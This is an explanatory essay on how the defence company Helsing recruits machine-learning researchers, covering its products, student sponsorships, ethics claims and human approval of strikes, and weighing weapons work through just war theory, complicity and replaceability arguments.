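# Helsing's recruitment of machine-learning researchers and the ethics of AI talent in defence

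## Helsing and how it hires machine-learning researchers

Helsing is a defence company based in Munich. It makes artificial-intelligence software for armed forces. It also makes strike drones, which are uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and explode on reaching their target. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the company in March 2021. Reil had studied computational biology at Oxford and then started NaturalMotion, a games company that Zynga later bought. Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry. Köhler was a machine-learning engineer who had his own deep-learning company, Hellsicht.

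Helsing began by writing software for other companies' weapons. Its early partners included the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab. It later moved into hardware. Ukrainian manufacturers build its HF-1, a cheap strike drone with a plywood fuselage. In December 2024 Helsing announced the HX-2, a drone with a range of about 100 kilometres, which it makes itself in southern Germany. In June 2025 it agreed to buy Grob Aircraft, a German maker of light aircraft, and three months later it unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet that it hopes to fly in 2027. It still sells software. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026), it released a new AI product to compete with Palantir, the American data-analysis company.

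Investors have funded this expansion before most of the sales have come in. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round*, put the company's value after the July 2026 round at $18 billion, up from a reported €12 billion a year earlier. Helsing said it remained predominantly European-owned. In July 2025 Reil had put the share of EU investors at 80%, according to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), an account of the company's first press day. American money filled much of the new round, according to Dina (2026) in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*. That doesn't contradict Helsing's statement, but the mix of investors matters a little for recruitment because Helsing presents itself to engineers as a European alternative to American employers. In April 2025 former Helsing employees, investors and military experts raised concerns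 about overpriced drones and unreliable software.

Helsing's AI researchers work on several different problems. In electronic warfare (detecting, identifying, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and radio signals), they build software that assesses threats to a Eurofighter jet in real time. Centaur, an AI agent for piloting fighters in air combat, flew a Saab Gripen E in trials in May and June 2025. For the strike drones, researchers develop vision software that picks out possible targets in sensor images. They also train foundation models, large neural networks that learn from broad data and that engineers then adapt to many tasks. The French company Mistral AI is a partner on these models, and its *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) describes joint work on models that combine vision, language and action so that a machine can interpret its surroundings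 and communicate with its operator.

Köhler told journalists at the press day that the same engine runs Helsing's models in the Eurofighter programme and on a small drone. A researcher who improves a shared component therefore contributes to several weapons, including some that did not exist when the researcher signed the contract.

### Growth and the market for talent

Helsing had 600 employees in July 2025, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Resilience Media. Another count for 2025 is 900. A company profile on the website of Formula Student Germany, a student racing competition that Helsing sponsored in 2026, gives over 1,000. These figures cover all staff, including drone assemblers and retired fighter pilots, and do not separate out machine-learning researchers. Some of the later growth may have come from the addition of Grob's workforce.

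The managers who spoke at the press day said that most of the people they want to hire work for a few American companies. Sam Rogerson, the chief operating officer, said that the technology giants have the best talent. Such people are expensive, and they want to be more than "coders for hire". Rogerson also thought that long experience is not necessarily useful in AI, because the knowledge that matters comes from the advances of the last two or three years.

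That view is convenient for an employer that wants to recruit people soon after their master's degree. It is probably right about technique, since methods go out of date quickly. It seems much less right about running a laboratory, and Helsing itself introduced its best-known research hire by citing more than a decade of experience building and leading AI teams.

Köhler said that state-of-the-art research needs access to data centres and a problem big enough to justify the cost, and that public academia can no longer offer this: "You only find this at Meta, at Google, at Tesla". In Köhler's account, European governments make this worse by spreading funds across national programmes instead of picking champions, so anyone who wants to do frontier research must join a private laboratory. Helsing has raised enough private capital to put what Köhler called a "huge resource" into hiring. The managers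 added that venture-funded defence companies spend closer to 30–40% on research and development, against around 3% at traditional contractors, though both figures come from the managers themselves.

Köhler's point about the cost of training the largest models is well founded. But much useful machine-learning research needs far less computing power, and much of Helsing's work, such as making a model fit on a small drone or measuring how often it fails, looks closer to that kind. The argument also weakens Helsing's own position. If resources decide who does the best research, Meta and Google are still far ahead of a company whose record funding round was $1.8 billion, and the partnership with Mistral suggests that Helsing does not expect to build everything alone.

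### Senior hires from large technology companies

Antoine Bordes is the clearest case of a researcher who left a leading AI laboratory for Helsing. He had been global co-managing director of Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's research laboratory. On 15 March 2023, Helsing (2023) announced his appointment as vice president for artificial intelligence, in charge of its AI researchers and engineers, and described him as one of a growing number of employees without a traditional defence background. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Executive Joins European Defense Startup to Develop AI* (2023) reported the move the same day and quoted Bordes, who had spent nine years at Meta, calling the war in Ukraine "a big driver".

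He has stayed long enough to influence the company. By July 2025 he was chief scientist and was presenting Area 9, an internal incubator with its own team, budget and objectives, which was supposed to reach 40–50 people by the end of that year. Much of Helsing's work with Mistral happens there. In June 2026 he spoke to students at a leading French engineering school. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026) lists him as chief scientific officer.

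The named examples after Bordes are weaker, since neither came from a research post. Marcel Gordon, the vice president for product, spent ten years at Google, according to a biography from the Alan Turing Institute, but he built products there and then worked at Shift Technology, a company in Paris, before joining Helsing. Sifted reported that Rogerson spent nearly eight years at Palantir and was head of engineering there, but Palantir already had military customers.

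At the press day, Reil and Scherf stressed that Helsing is a European company with European talent, much of it "repatriated" from big American technology firms. The company gave no number. Bordes was already Meta's most senior AI expert in Europe when he left, and Gordon had worked for Google in Zurich, London and Paris. Of the two, only Bordes came to Helsing directly from an American employer, and neither moved back from America to join. Many less prominent engineers may well have returned from California, but so far the only source for that is the company itself.

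### Buying whole teams

Helsing has also gained researchers by buying the companies they worked for. It absorbed Köhler's Hellsicht, and in 2022 it bought Design AI, whose founders, Frederik Mattwich and Keesiu Wong, had met as students at the Technical University of Munich. In *How we got into defence tech and why we're joining Helsing*, Mattwich and Wong describe how they built a profitable business of about 20 people that sold AI projects to clients in media, retail, construction and several other industries.

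Design AI had done defence work as well as civilian work. Its team had written route-planning algorithms for defence, a system for interpreting video, and a mission-planning tool that used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The European Defence Agency gave the company its innovation prize in 2021. Mattwich and Wong wrote that defence had fascinated them more than any of their other projects, and that they would bring reinforcement learning and mission planning in particular to Helsing.

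Through the takeover, Helsing got people who had already worked together and done military projects, and it did not have to persuade each of them to join. The consultancy's founders chose to sell and explained why, but their employees had joined a general AI consultancy and got a new employer without applying to it. They could leave, but that takes more resolve than not applying in the first place.

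### Students

Helsing reaches students well before they graduate. A list of openings it published in 2025 includes a master's internship in computer vision in Paris and doctoral internships in AI safety (London or Berlin) and generative AI (Munich). Helsing's *AI Research Intern (PhD)* posting also offers a generative AI placement in London. These internships are research posts in the same subjects as the permanent jobs, so they give both Helsing and the students a trial period.

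Helsing reaches a wider group of potential recruits through sponsorship. In February 2025 it was a gold sponsor of IC Hack, a student-run programming competition at Imperial College London with over 600 participants. More than 100 of them attended Helsing's technical talk on the programming language Rust, and 23 teams entered its prize category, for the best use of AI to help human decision-making. The winning project simulated risks in supply chains. Helsing said one purpose of its involvement was to meet "Europe’s stand-out talent".

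Helsing's involvement in Formula Student, where university teams design and race their own cars, leads more directly to jobs. The company sponsors the German competition and backs teams from ETH Zürich, the Technical University of Munich and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Helsing's *Deployed Engineering* describes a June weekend when all three teams brought their cars to Grob's airfield for a field trial. The author compares the students' work with that of Helsing's "deployed AI engineers", who take software to wherever the customer uses it, and ends by inviting readers to apply. About a third of the company's software hires end up in that role, after the same interviews as other software engineers.

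Helsing also set the teams a written challenge for the 2026 season. According to Formula Student Germany's *Helsing’s 2026 “The Truth is in the Field” Challenge*, teams could submit short reports on software deployment, autonomous performance and safety systems, with their best two scores counting. Helsing posted a job advertisement open only to that year's participants, with autonomous systems among the backgrounds it wanted. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing a complete path from sponsorship to employment, but it is unknown how many students have been hired this way.

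Hackathons, where teams build a prototype in a day or two, work in a similar way. Helsing was the main outside sponsor of one in Tallinn and Kyiv where, according to Helsing's *AI for Ukraine Recovery Hackathon*, 28 teams spent 48 hours on problems such as damage assessment, cybersecurity and mental health. It ran another at a Rust conference in Britain, with quadcopters and remote-controlled cars. Helsing, the arms maker BAE Systems and others were also partners in an event that, according to Future Forces, Isembard and EDTH's *2025 London Defence Tech Hackathon*, aimed to connect young engineers with start-ups, investors and national security officials.

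The London event was about defence, but at most of the others students met Helsing through race cars, supply chains or post-war reconstruction. This wasn't underhand, since the company's name and business were no secret and student competitions rarely involve weapons, whoever sponsors them. But it means students can get to know and like Helsing's engineers well before they have to think about what an HX-2 does.

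### Advertised posts

Most of the research vacancies share a job title, with a speciality added, and have similar requirements. Applicants need a master's degree in a relevant subject, solid programming skills and the habit of reading new papers and turning them into working code. A doctorate and publications at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are usually optional. The full advertisements do not require military or defence-industry experience, which fits Rogerson's remarks. The wish for conference papers fits Köhler's less well, since academics publish at those conferences too. It suggests that Helsing still relies on universities to train its researchers and identify the good ones.

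Helsing's *AI Research Engineer* (2026) for foundation models, posted in January, is the most technically demanding post. The successful candidate will use Helsing's own data to train and fine-tune models that handle images and text together, and must be comfortable writing custom network layers and code that distributes training across many processors. The signal-processing post, listed on Bulldogjob, also requires at least a master's degree in signal processing, machine learning, robotics or communication engineering.

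Helsing's job posts differ in how much they reveal about the product. *AI Research Engineer* (2026), a reinforcement-learning post from March, describes the job as building, as part of Centaur, the "autonomy brain" of the CA-1 Europa, which the company calls an unmanned combat aerial vehicle. The foundation-models post offers work on "foundational intelligence for the physical world" that will power "our different products". Anyone who applies to a defence company knows its general business, but only the first post identifies the weapon the work is for.

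Helsing advertises "competitive" pay with stock options but gives no figure. The March posts offer up to €2,500 towards relocation and four weeks of temporary housing, which would help someone moving from Paris to Munich but would do little to attract a senior researcher from California. Presumably Helsing negotiates separately with people like Bordes.

Helsing's *AI Research Engineer* (2026), one of the March vacancies, advertises an AI safety post in a team called AI Assurance, which tests the company's own products. The researcher defines the conditions in which a system should work, measures how reliable it is within them, and checks how well it works when an adversary tries to fool it. This is narrower than what many machine-learning researchers associate with AI safety, which is preventing advanced AI systems from pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

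Much of the job concerns uncertainty. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence in a hundred identifications should be right in about ninety of them. On a strike drone, an overconfident model could lead an operator to approve an attack on the wrong vehicle, so this work might well save lives. It also makes the weapon more effective and easier to sell. The advertisement lists evaluating products and reporting the findings among the researcher's tasks, but does not mention any authority to hold a product back.

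## The case Helsing makes to engineers

Helsing's founders and staff have explained their reasons for defence work in interviews, blog posts, a talk to students and the ethics statement on the company's website. Put together, the reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. Open societies must be able to defend themselves, and defence now depends on software.
2. Democracies will fall behind if their best engineers refuse to do this work.
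3. Engineers who refuse leave the ethical choices to someone else.
4. Helsing limits which countries it sells to and what its weapons may do without a person's approval, and this makes the work acceptable.

The conclusion has a weak version, that an engineer may work at Helsing, and a strong version, that a capable engineer ought to. On *Dedication To Mission*, its page about itself, Helsing calls protecting open societies a "civic duty", which points to the strong version. But people can do that duty as taxpayers, nurses or reservists, so the strong version also needs the claim that democracies are short of willing engineers. The weak version doesn't need that claim and depends mostly on the limits Helsing sets for itself.

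### Does defence depend on software?

In *Why do you work for a defence tech company?*, a post on Helsing's blog from about 2022, an employee named Laura called defence "an essential part of our democracy". She was 23, had turned an internship into a permanent job, and was not a machine-learning researcher. A pacifist would reject her claim, but with a war in Ukraine most Europeans probably would not. Helsing's case also rests on its claim that "defence has become a software problem", which is more contestable.

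Ukraine's DELTA combat system is good evidence that software matters. The country's defence ministry said in August 2025 that DELTA was in use at every level of Ukraine's forces and supported the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026).

Helsing's own history counts against the slogan, though. On an earlier version of its company page, Helsing offered only to improve "existing hardware assets". It now offers its own hardware too. According to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, Scherf said at the July 2025 press day that Helsing made the change because users wanted new capabilities faster than it could integrate its software into older systems. Köhler added that the war had shown how much the speed and scale of weapons production mattered. Helsing found that it had to build aircraft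 to get its software to the front, so software is clearly not the only bottleneck, though it may still be Europe's best chance of an advantage.

The premise also gives an engineer little reason to join Helsing unless its software works, and the evidence on that is mixed. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported criticism of both quality and price. Ukrainian soldiers said the software performed worse than the software on much cheaper drones. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, the Ukrainian officer Oleksandr Karpiuk said an HF-1 cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Helsing's Ukrainian partner had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If both HF-1 figures were right, nearly nine-tenths of the price went to software, support and profit.

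Simon Brunjes, who leads Helsing's land business and its drone work in Ukraine, denied that the price was so high. He said drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost. The founder of a drone laboratory in Kyiv told Bloomberg that the software had had problems but now worked really well and was updated weekly.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported more serious problems with the HX-2, based on a presentation prepared in the German defence ministry. According to the Kyiv Post's summary of the report, only 25% of the drones managed to launch in one Ukrainian regiment's frontline tests. The drones also lacked the AI components that a machine-learning engineer would have worked on, which were for finding targets and for guidance in mid-flight and on the final approach. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved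 the presentation. Helsing (2026) replied the same day that the HX-2 had hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order it.

Both accounts could be true, since tests outside Ukraine probably involve nothing like Russian jamming. Militarnyi's *WELT* cites a Ukrainian document that recorded five hits in 14 cases. With so few attempts, the true hit rate could easily be anywhere from about one in six to three in five.

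DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) is the best independent account so far, because its reporter accompanied a drone crew. The HX-2's motor failed to start. On a later attempt the drone took off, but the crew aborted the flight because of cloud. On their next deployment, which the reporter saw only on video, they hit a truck. Karpiuk, apparently the same man who had complained about the price, told DW that the HF-1 had also started badly, that Helsing had responded to feedback, and that the HF-1 had hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. He wanted to keep using the HX-2. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, which is fair and much more modest than its January statement.

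An engineer who joins to help Ukraine would therefore work on a weapon that at least one unit finds promising but unreliable. The unreliability could be a reason to join, since there are many problems to fix. But it's still unclear whether spending money on Helsing's software defends people better than spending the same amount on cheaper drones.

### Would democracies fall behind?

Reil has traced Helsing's origins to Europe's weak response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and to the 2018 protest by Google staff against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, quotes his reaction to the protest: "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?" Mattwich and Wong gave a similar reason for joining Helsing. They wanted to keep democratic nations "at the forefront" of military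 AI. Reil also presented the work as urgent at the press day, where, according to Resilience Media, he said that anyone who waits five to seven years "simply cannot catch up anymore".

The answer to Reil's question turned out to be Palantir. Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*, reported that Palantir's Maven software leads the market and is already part of Pentagon and NATO workflows. The United States still got the technology after some excellent engineers at one company refused to work on it, though their refusal may have affected who supplied it. Europeans who don't want to depend on an American supplier have a reason to want a European one. This seems to be the strongest form of Helsing's premise, though it is much more modest than the claim that democracies will lose to Russia or China if engineers stay away.

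Köhler's remarks about resources raise another problem for the pitch. "No matter how smart your scientists are", he told the journalists, the money and computing power behind them make a big difference. If Europe is short of capital rather than talent, one more talented researcher matters less than the pitch implies. Both could be scarce, and Helsing, which has just raised $1.8 billion, may now be shorter of people than of money. But a shortage at Helsing doesn't establish a shortage across Europe. A researcher who leaves a European university or civilian robotics company for Helsing adds to Europe's defence capability but takes something from its academic research or civilian robotics.

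### Leaving the choices to others

Helsing says in its ethics statement that societies which care about ethics "cannot leave" the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties. Laura, a Helsing employee, wanted military technology that complied with European values, and thought a closed circle of defence veterans was making too many of the decisions. A Helsing designer argued in *Why I left consumer tech for defense* that if people who care about human factors and ethics stay away, "the systems get built anyway -- just worse".

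Bordes made the case to first-year students at École Polytechnique in June 2026. According to the school, they asked him about privacy, funding, ethics and the excessive use of robots in the military. One student raised the fear of ending up on the "wrong side of history". Bordes replied that he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but that other powers were developing such systems too and Europe could not depend on countries that did not share its values: "If you’re not at the table, you’re on the menu." Another student asked whether an army without humans was possible. He said it was hard to imagine fighter jets piloted only by AI, and predicted mixed fleets with more aircraft and fewer pilots in the air.

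Bordes said the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands." He thought engineers could help by designing interfaces that set limits and require several military experts to validate a decision. He also told the students that military matters had once seemed very distant to him, and that when he left Meta he had asked himself the same questions he now hears from the engineers he interviews.

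The school published this account, and its president had opened the event by urging Europeans to commit fully to defence AI, so it may omit some sharper exchanges. Even so, Bordes's answers in it are hard to reconcile. He offered engineers influence over how a weapon works, but he also said that "we are not the decision-makers" and that engineers are responsible for the technology and soldiers for strategy on the battlefield. If engineers decide little, they give up little influence to others by refusing the work, so the strength of the premise depends on whether people inside a company can change what it builds.

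### Selling only to democracies

Helsing says it sells only to democracies. At first it used the Economist's Democracy Index to decide which countries qualified. Contrary Research reports that the index did not settle borderline cases or account for a country's moral standards in a conflict. Helsing now has what it calls "quantitative and qualitative guidelines". Staff discuss cases in company-wide ethics workshops, and the co-founders make the final decision. Bordes told the students that Helsing trusts France, Germany, the United Kingdom and their allies, but reserves the right to choose among countries internally.

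Helsing's pledge is hard to apply even within Europe. In July 2023 Wired asked the founders about Poland and Hungary, both EU and NATO members whose governments the EU was then accusing of undermining the rule of law. The founders did not answer, perhaps for the ordinary commercial reason that they did not want to insult a possible customer. But refusing Poland would have meant withholding weapons from the eastern flank of NATO, which Reil says Europe must protect, and if Helsing accepted any NATO member, the pledge would add little to existing alliances.

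The pledge also covers less than it seems to. Elected governments have fought unjust wars, so selling only to democracies does not ensure that customers will use strike drones justly. A government can also become less democratic after it has bought the product. Helsing's newest software, Clarity, runs on infrastructure the customer owns, and customers keep authority over their data, the deployed models and the system's operation. This is a selling point for European governments that worry about American control, but it presumably also leaves Helsing with little control if a customer changes for the worse.

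Outsiders can only partly check the pledge. Helsing has named some of its customers, and the ones Contrary Research lists (Germany, Ukraine and Estonia) are consistent with it. In its ethics statement, Helsing promises "transparent and standardised" internal processes, but the statement does not include the guidelines or the name of any country the company has turned down.

### Who approves an attack

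In 2023 Reil denied that Helsing was making autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Helsing's HX-2 attack drone followed in 2024. *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that it can navigate without GPS or a pilot's instructions. The drone is consistent with Reil's denial because Helsing's policy is that a person approves each strike.

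Brunjes said at the press day that Helsing's policy is that the operator must approve an attack, and that the company lengthens the time between finding a target and deciding to strike it. If the drone loses contact before the operator has approved a target, it flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and a person decides again. Ukrinform, but not Resilience Media, also reported that once the operator has approved the target and the drone has locked on, it can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link. If a civilian car pulls up after the link fails, the operator can't call the drone off. Brunjes said he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic.

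He also said that Helsing could remove the human from the process. According to Resilience Media, the company has decided on moral grounds not to support full autonomy. Ukrinform quoted him more cautiously, as saying that Helsing is not implementing the feature for Ukrainian forces "at this time" because the drones operate on Ukrainian territory. Resilience Media also paraphrased him as saying that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be different, since a country could lose to an enemy that did not share its scruples.

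That position is defensible, and some military ethicists would probably agree with it. But it makes human approval depend on a judgement about present circumstances, and that judgement could change in the war Helsing says it exists to deter, so a recruit who joins because they believe a human will always approve attacks has misunderstood the policy.

Scherf sounded firmer in February 2026. According to osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*, he denied that Helsing builds autonomous killing machines, and said that many of his employees came from outside defence and wanted to be able to stand behind their products morally. Yet Helsing's *Latest News* announced the CA-1 Europa as "an autonomous fighter jet". Bordes expects the pilots of future fleets to intervene "only when necessary", which is looser than approving every attack. Contrary Research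 describes even the HX-2 as having a human "in or on the loop". A person on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it, but does not have to approve each attack.

Clarity, which Helsing launched in November 2026, extends the same issue from single drones to whole military units. Hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes it as a platform for detecting and assigning targets. Hundreds of AI agents search sensor feeds, public sources and written reports for military assets and positions. Stanciuc says a person then checks the evidence, chooses what to attack and approves each transfer of target information to a weapon. According to Helsing, the software proposes a target only if its confidence is high, separate sources support the finding and the operator agrees. It also logs who made each decision.

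On paper, this keeps a human in the loop at every step that matters. The best reason for doubt comes from Helsing's own ethics statement, which acknowledges that a person's ability to scrutinise AI depends strongly on mental load, fatigue, interface design and how reliable the AI seems. Helsing's Altra software lets a single operator control dozens of strike drones. If thirty drones each found a possible target within ten minutes, the operator would have an average of twenty seconds for each target. Better AI may make the problem worse, since people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

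The pauses that Brunjes described and the multiple approvals that Bordes suggested are sensible responses. An outsider would need to know how long the pauses last and how often operators reject a target that the software proposes, but Helsing has given no figures for either. DW's reporting offers some outside support for the policy on strike drones, since the crew's commander said that the pilot confirms the target before the HX-2 continues on its own. There is no such evidence yet for Clarity, and Helsing has not disclosed whether any armed force uses it.

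Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, asked how much responsibility the logging system will leave with the operator. The question also matters to engineers because the log, as Helsing describes it, would identify the soldier who confirmed a bad target but not whoever decided how much confidence counts as "high".

### Compute, hard problems and stock

Scherf says that the conviction that Europe's democracies are under attack helped attract "amazing talent". Helsing also offers things that a researcher might want from any employer, including the computing power Köhler promised and difficult technical problems. A Helsing blog post on object detection describes problems outside mainstream research, such as learning during a mission and combining several kinds of sensor. A Helsing job advertisement on aijobs.ai offers work at "the state of the art" in reinforcement learning and generative AI. Mattwich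 and Wong listed the technical demands of defence work and added that "we enjoy a challenge".

Laura's post starts with democracy and European values, but much of it is about mentoring from one of the chief executives, support for women in leadership and the chance to run projects at 23. She wrote that "the most important factor are the people behind all of this". That is a good and common reason to take a job, but it doesn't show that the work is right, because it would apply equally well to a friendly company that sold to dictators.

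On top of salary, Helsing also advertises 22 weeks of fully paid parental leave for primary caregivers, but its stock options may be worth more. Investors valued the company at €5 billion in late 2024 and at $18 billion in July 2026, so options granted before that rise have probably gained a lot of value, even after dilution. In July 2025 Reil said that Helsing had no plans to go public at that point and would never sell itself to another company, which makes it harder for staff to turn their options into cash.

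Stock also has ethical implications because it gives employees a personal interest in higher sales. Unvested options usually lapse when an employee leaves, so those with the largest unvested grants would lose the most by resigning over a change of policy.

### What a recruit has agreed to

When Laura joined Helsing in 2022, the company offered to improve other companies' hardware. It now makes strike drones and targeting software and is developing a combat jet. The ethics text on its current company page is identical to the text on the old one. Helsing could keep the wording through all these changes because it names no product and rules out no use.

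Recruits have therefore accepted a mission and a procedure for interpreting it. Helsing says it holds regular ethics workshops, tries to think through difficult cases in advance, and is proud that ethics comes up in nearly every interview. Bordes's remark about the engineers he interviews fits this last claim. The procedure has some value, because people who have discussed a case beforehand are probably better at noticing when a real one arrives. But the ethics statement gives employees no vote, no right to refuse a project and no promise that the company will tell them when it relaxes a limit.

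Helsing encourages candidates to ask critical questions, so they could ask under what conditions it would let a strike drone attack without human approval, and whether an engineer who objected could move to another team and keep their stock. They would learn more from a written answer than from the ethics statement.

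## Whether a researcher may build weapons

Philosophers who discuss weapons work often start with a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. In *Against Utilitarianism*, part of a 1973 book, Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. George's health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research harder.

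A utilitarian, who judges actions only by the total good and harm they lead to, would say George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was far from obvious, because utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. He connected this idea with integrity, meaning roughly that people live by their deepest commitments and can't drop them whenever doing so would lead to a better overall result.

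The consequentialist reply is that George's refusal makes things worse for the people those weapons might kill, who would presumably prefer the reluctant chemist to the keen one. Williams anticipated the charge of squeamishness and answered that it only works on someone who already looks at George's feelings from a utilitarian point of view. That is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't address the harm to the victims.

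A Helsing applicant differs from George in two ways. Most people condemn chemical weapons outright, whereas an army can use a strike drone in a justified war. And George does good by being slow, while Helsing hires people because it expects them to be better than the next candidate. So four questions need separate answers:

- Is the use of the weapon justified?
- Does the builder share responsibility when someone misuses it?
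- Does it matter that someone else would otherwise do the job?
- May a person refuse on grounds of integrity, even if taking the job would do more good?

### Just and unjust wars

Just war theory has one set of rules for when a state may go to war and another for how soldiers may fight. The second requires soldiers to attack only military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers*, held engineers to both sets. Engineers are outside the chain of command, but they choose their employer, and therefore its customers, and which kinds of weapon to develop. Fichtelberg complained that professional codes require engineers to protect the public but do not address the particular problems of arms work.

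Philosophers disagree about how much the justice of a war's cause matters. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other as long as they follow the rules of war. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause wrong the defenders they kill, even when every shot is legal. If McMahan is right, an engineer who arms an aggressor cannot justify the work by the weapon's accuracy, because most of the accurate strikes also wrong the people they kill.

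Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, so the use of Helsing's drones there easily passes the test of just cause. But a weapon's design can still be used after the war that prompted it. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Galliott and Forge (2021) disagreed about what follows from such concerns. Forge concluded that a moral person does not do weapons research at all, while Galliott thought a blanket prohibition on taking part would have "unintended consequences due to its lack of nuance".

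Forge's rule seems too strong. If only scrupulous people followed it, unscrupulous governments would have the best weapons. A weaker rule would allow the work if there is strong assurance that customers will use the weapon only in a just cause and by just means. Helsing's pledge to sell only to democracies is a loose attempt at such an assurance. An export licence doesn't provide it either. Western governments have kept authorising arms exports to states where there is a clear risk of serious violations, according to E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*.

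### Complicity

If the assurance fails and a customer uses the drone to attack civilians, an engineer who helped build it may be complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for someone else's wrong because they knowingly contributed to it. Philosophers disagree about how much the size of the contribution matters. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. Kutz still held the crews accountable, because each intended to take part in what they did together. On this view, an engineer at Helsing isn't excused because a thousand other people work there.

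In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treated complicity as a matter of degree. It grows with the seriousness of the wrong, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

This suggests a distinction between a weapon's ordinary errors and its deliberate misuse. An engineer who helps build a target recogniser shares the purpose of hitting military vehicles, and knows that the recogniser will sometimes pick out the wrong one. Those errors are part of the product, so the engineer has to be able to argue that its legitimate use justifies them. A customer who deliberately attacks a hospital has a purpose the engineer doesn't share. The engineer's blame for that attack depends mostly on how foreseeable it was, so a company's choice of customers is an ethical concern for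 its staff as well as a legal one for the company.

### If someone else would do the job

According to the replaceability argument, taking a job does little harm if someone else would otherwise do the same work. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gave the standard philosophical version. MacAskill wrote about people who take well-paid jobs to give the money away, and he counted the arms industry among "morally controversial" careers, as distinct from "reprehensible" ones such as working as a hit man. He argued that a controversial career can be acceptable if it leaves nobody worse off than the replacement would have, or if the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good.

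Both conditions fit weapons research badly. A different engineer would build a recogniser that makes different mistakes, so different people would die. MacAskill accepted the same point about commodity traders. And when a strike drone works, its operator often intends to kill people. MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran those factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and few people join Helsing to do that.

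Better work can also increase the total number of errors. The numbers in the following example are all invented. An error is an attack on the wrong object, and every other attack hits its intended target.

| | Applicant takes the job | Replacement takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Errors | 240 | 225 |
| Intended targets hit | 11,760 | 8,775 |

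The applicant is the better engineer and builds the more accurate recogniser, but causes 15 more attacks on wrong targets. Over the original 9,000 attacks, the better system would have made 180 such errors, 45 fewer than the less accurate one. But because it is better, the army uses it for 3,000 more attacks, which add 60 errors. The better system reduces the total only if the army makes fewer than 11,250 attacks.

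In a just war, most people would probably accept 15 more errors for 2,985 more hits on an invading army, provided those hits helped to end the invasion. The total number of errors might even fall. If the defenders would otherwise have made those 3,000 attacks with artillery that went wrong 5% of the time, hiring the replacement would lead to 375 errors in all, and hiring the applicant would lead to 135 fewer. In an unjust war, on McMahan's view, the intended hits are also wrong. The applicant has then made 3,000 more wrongful attacks possible, and the lower error rate is hardly a defence.

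The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Helsing would fill the post. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointed out that some firms have no fixed number of vacancies and hire every qualified person they can find. Someone who joins such a firm displaces nobody. Helsing has grown so fast that it may well be one of these firms, at least when hiring researchers.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that popularised the replaceability argument, has backed away from it. *"Replaceability" isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) apologises for having presented a misleadingly simple version. 80,000 Hours says that skilled posts sometimes stay empty and that the top candidate is often much better than the next. It adds that if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. On most non-consequentialist views, it is also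 wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

Helsing's pitch, in which Reil asks who would do the work if Google's best engineers refused, makes sense only if such engineers are scarce. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the post stays empty and the army gets no recogniser. The applicant's expected contribution then rises from 2,985 extra hits to 4,740, and from 15 extra errors to 60. Scarcity increases both the good and the harm an engineer does. Someone who says "democracies need me" when counting the hits and "someone else would do it" when counting the errors is using two different estimates of the chance that the post stays empty.

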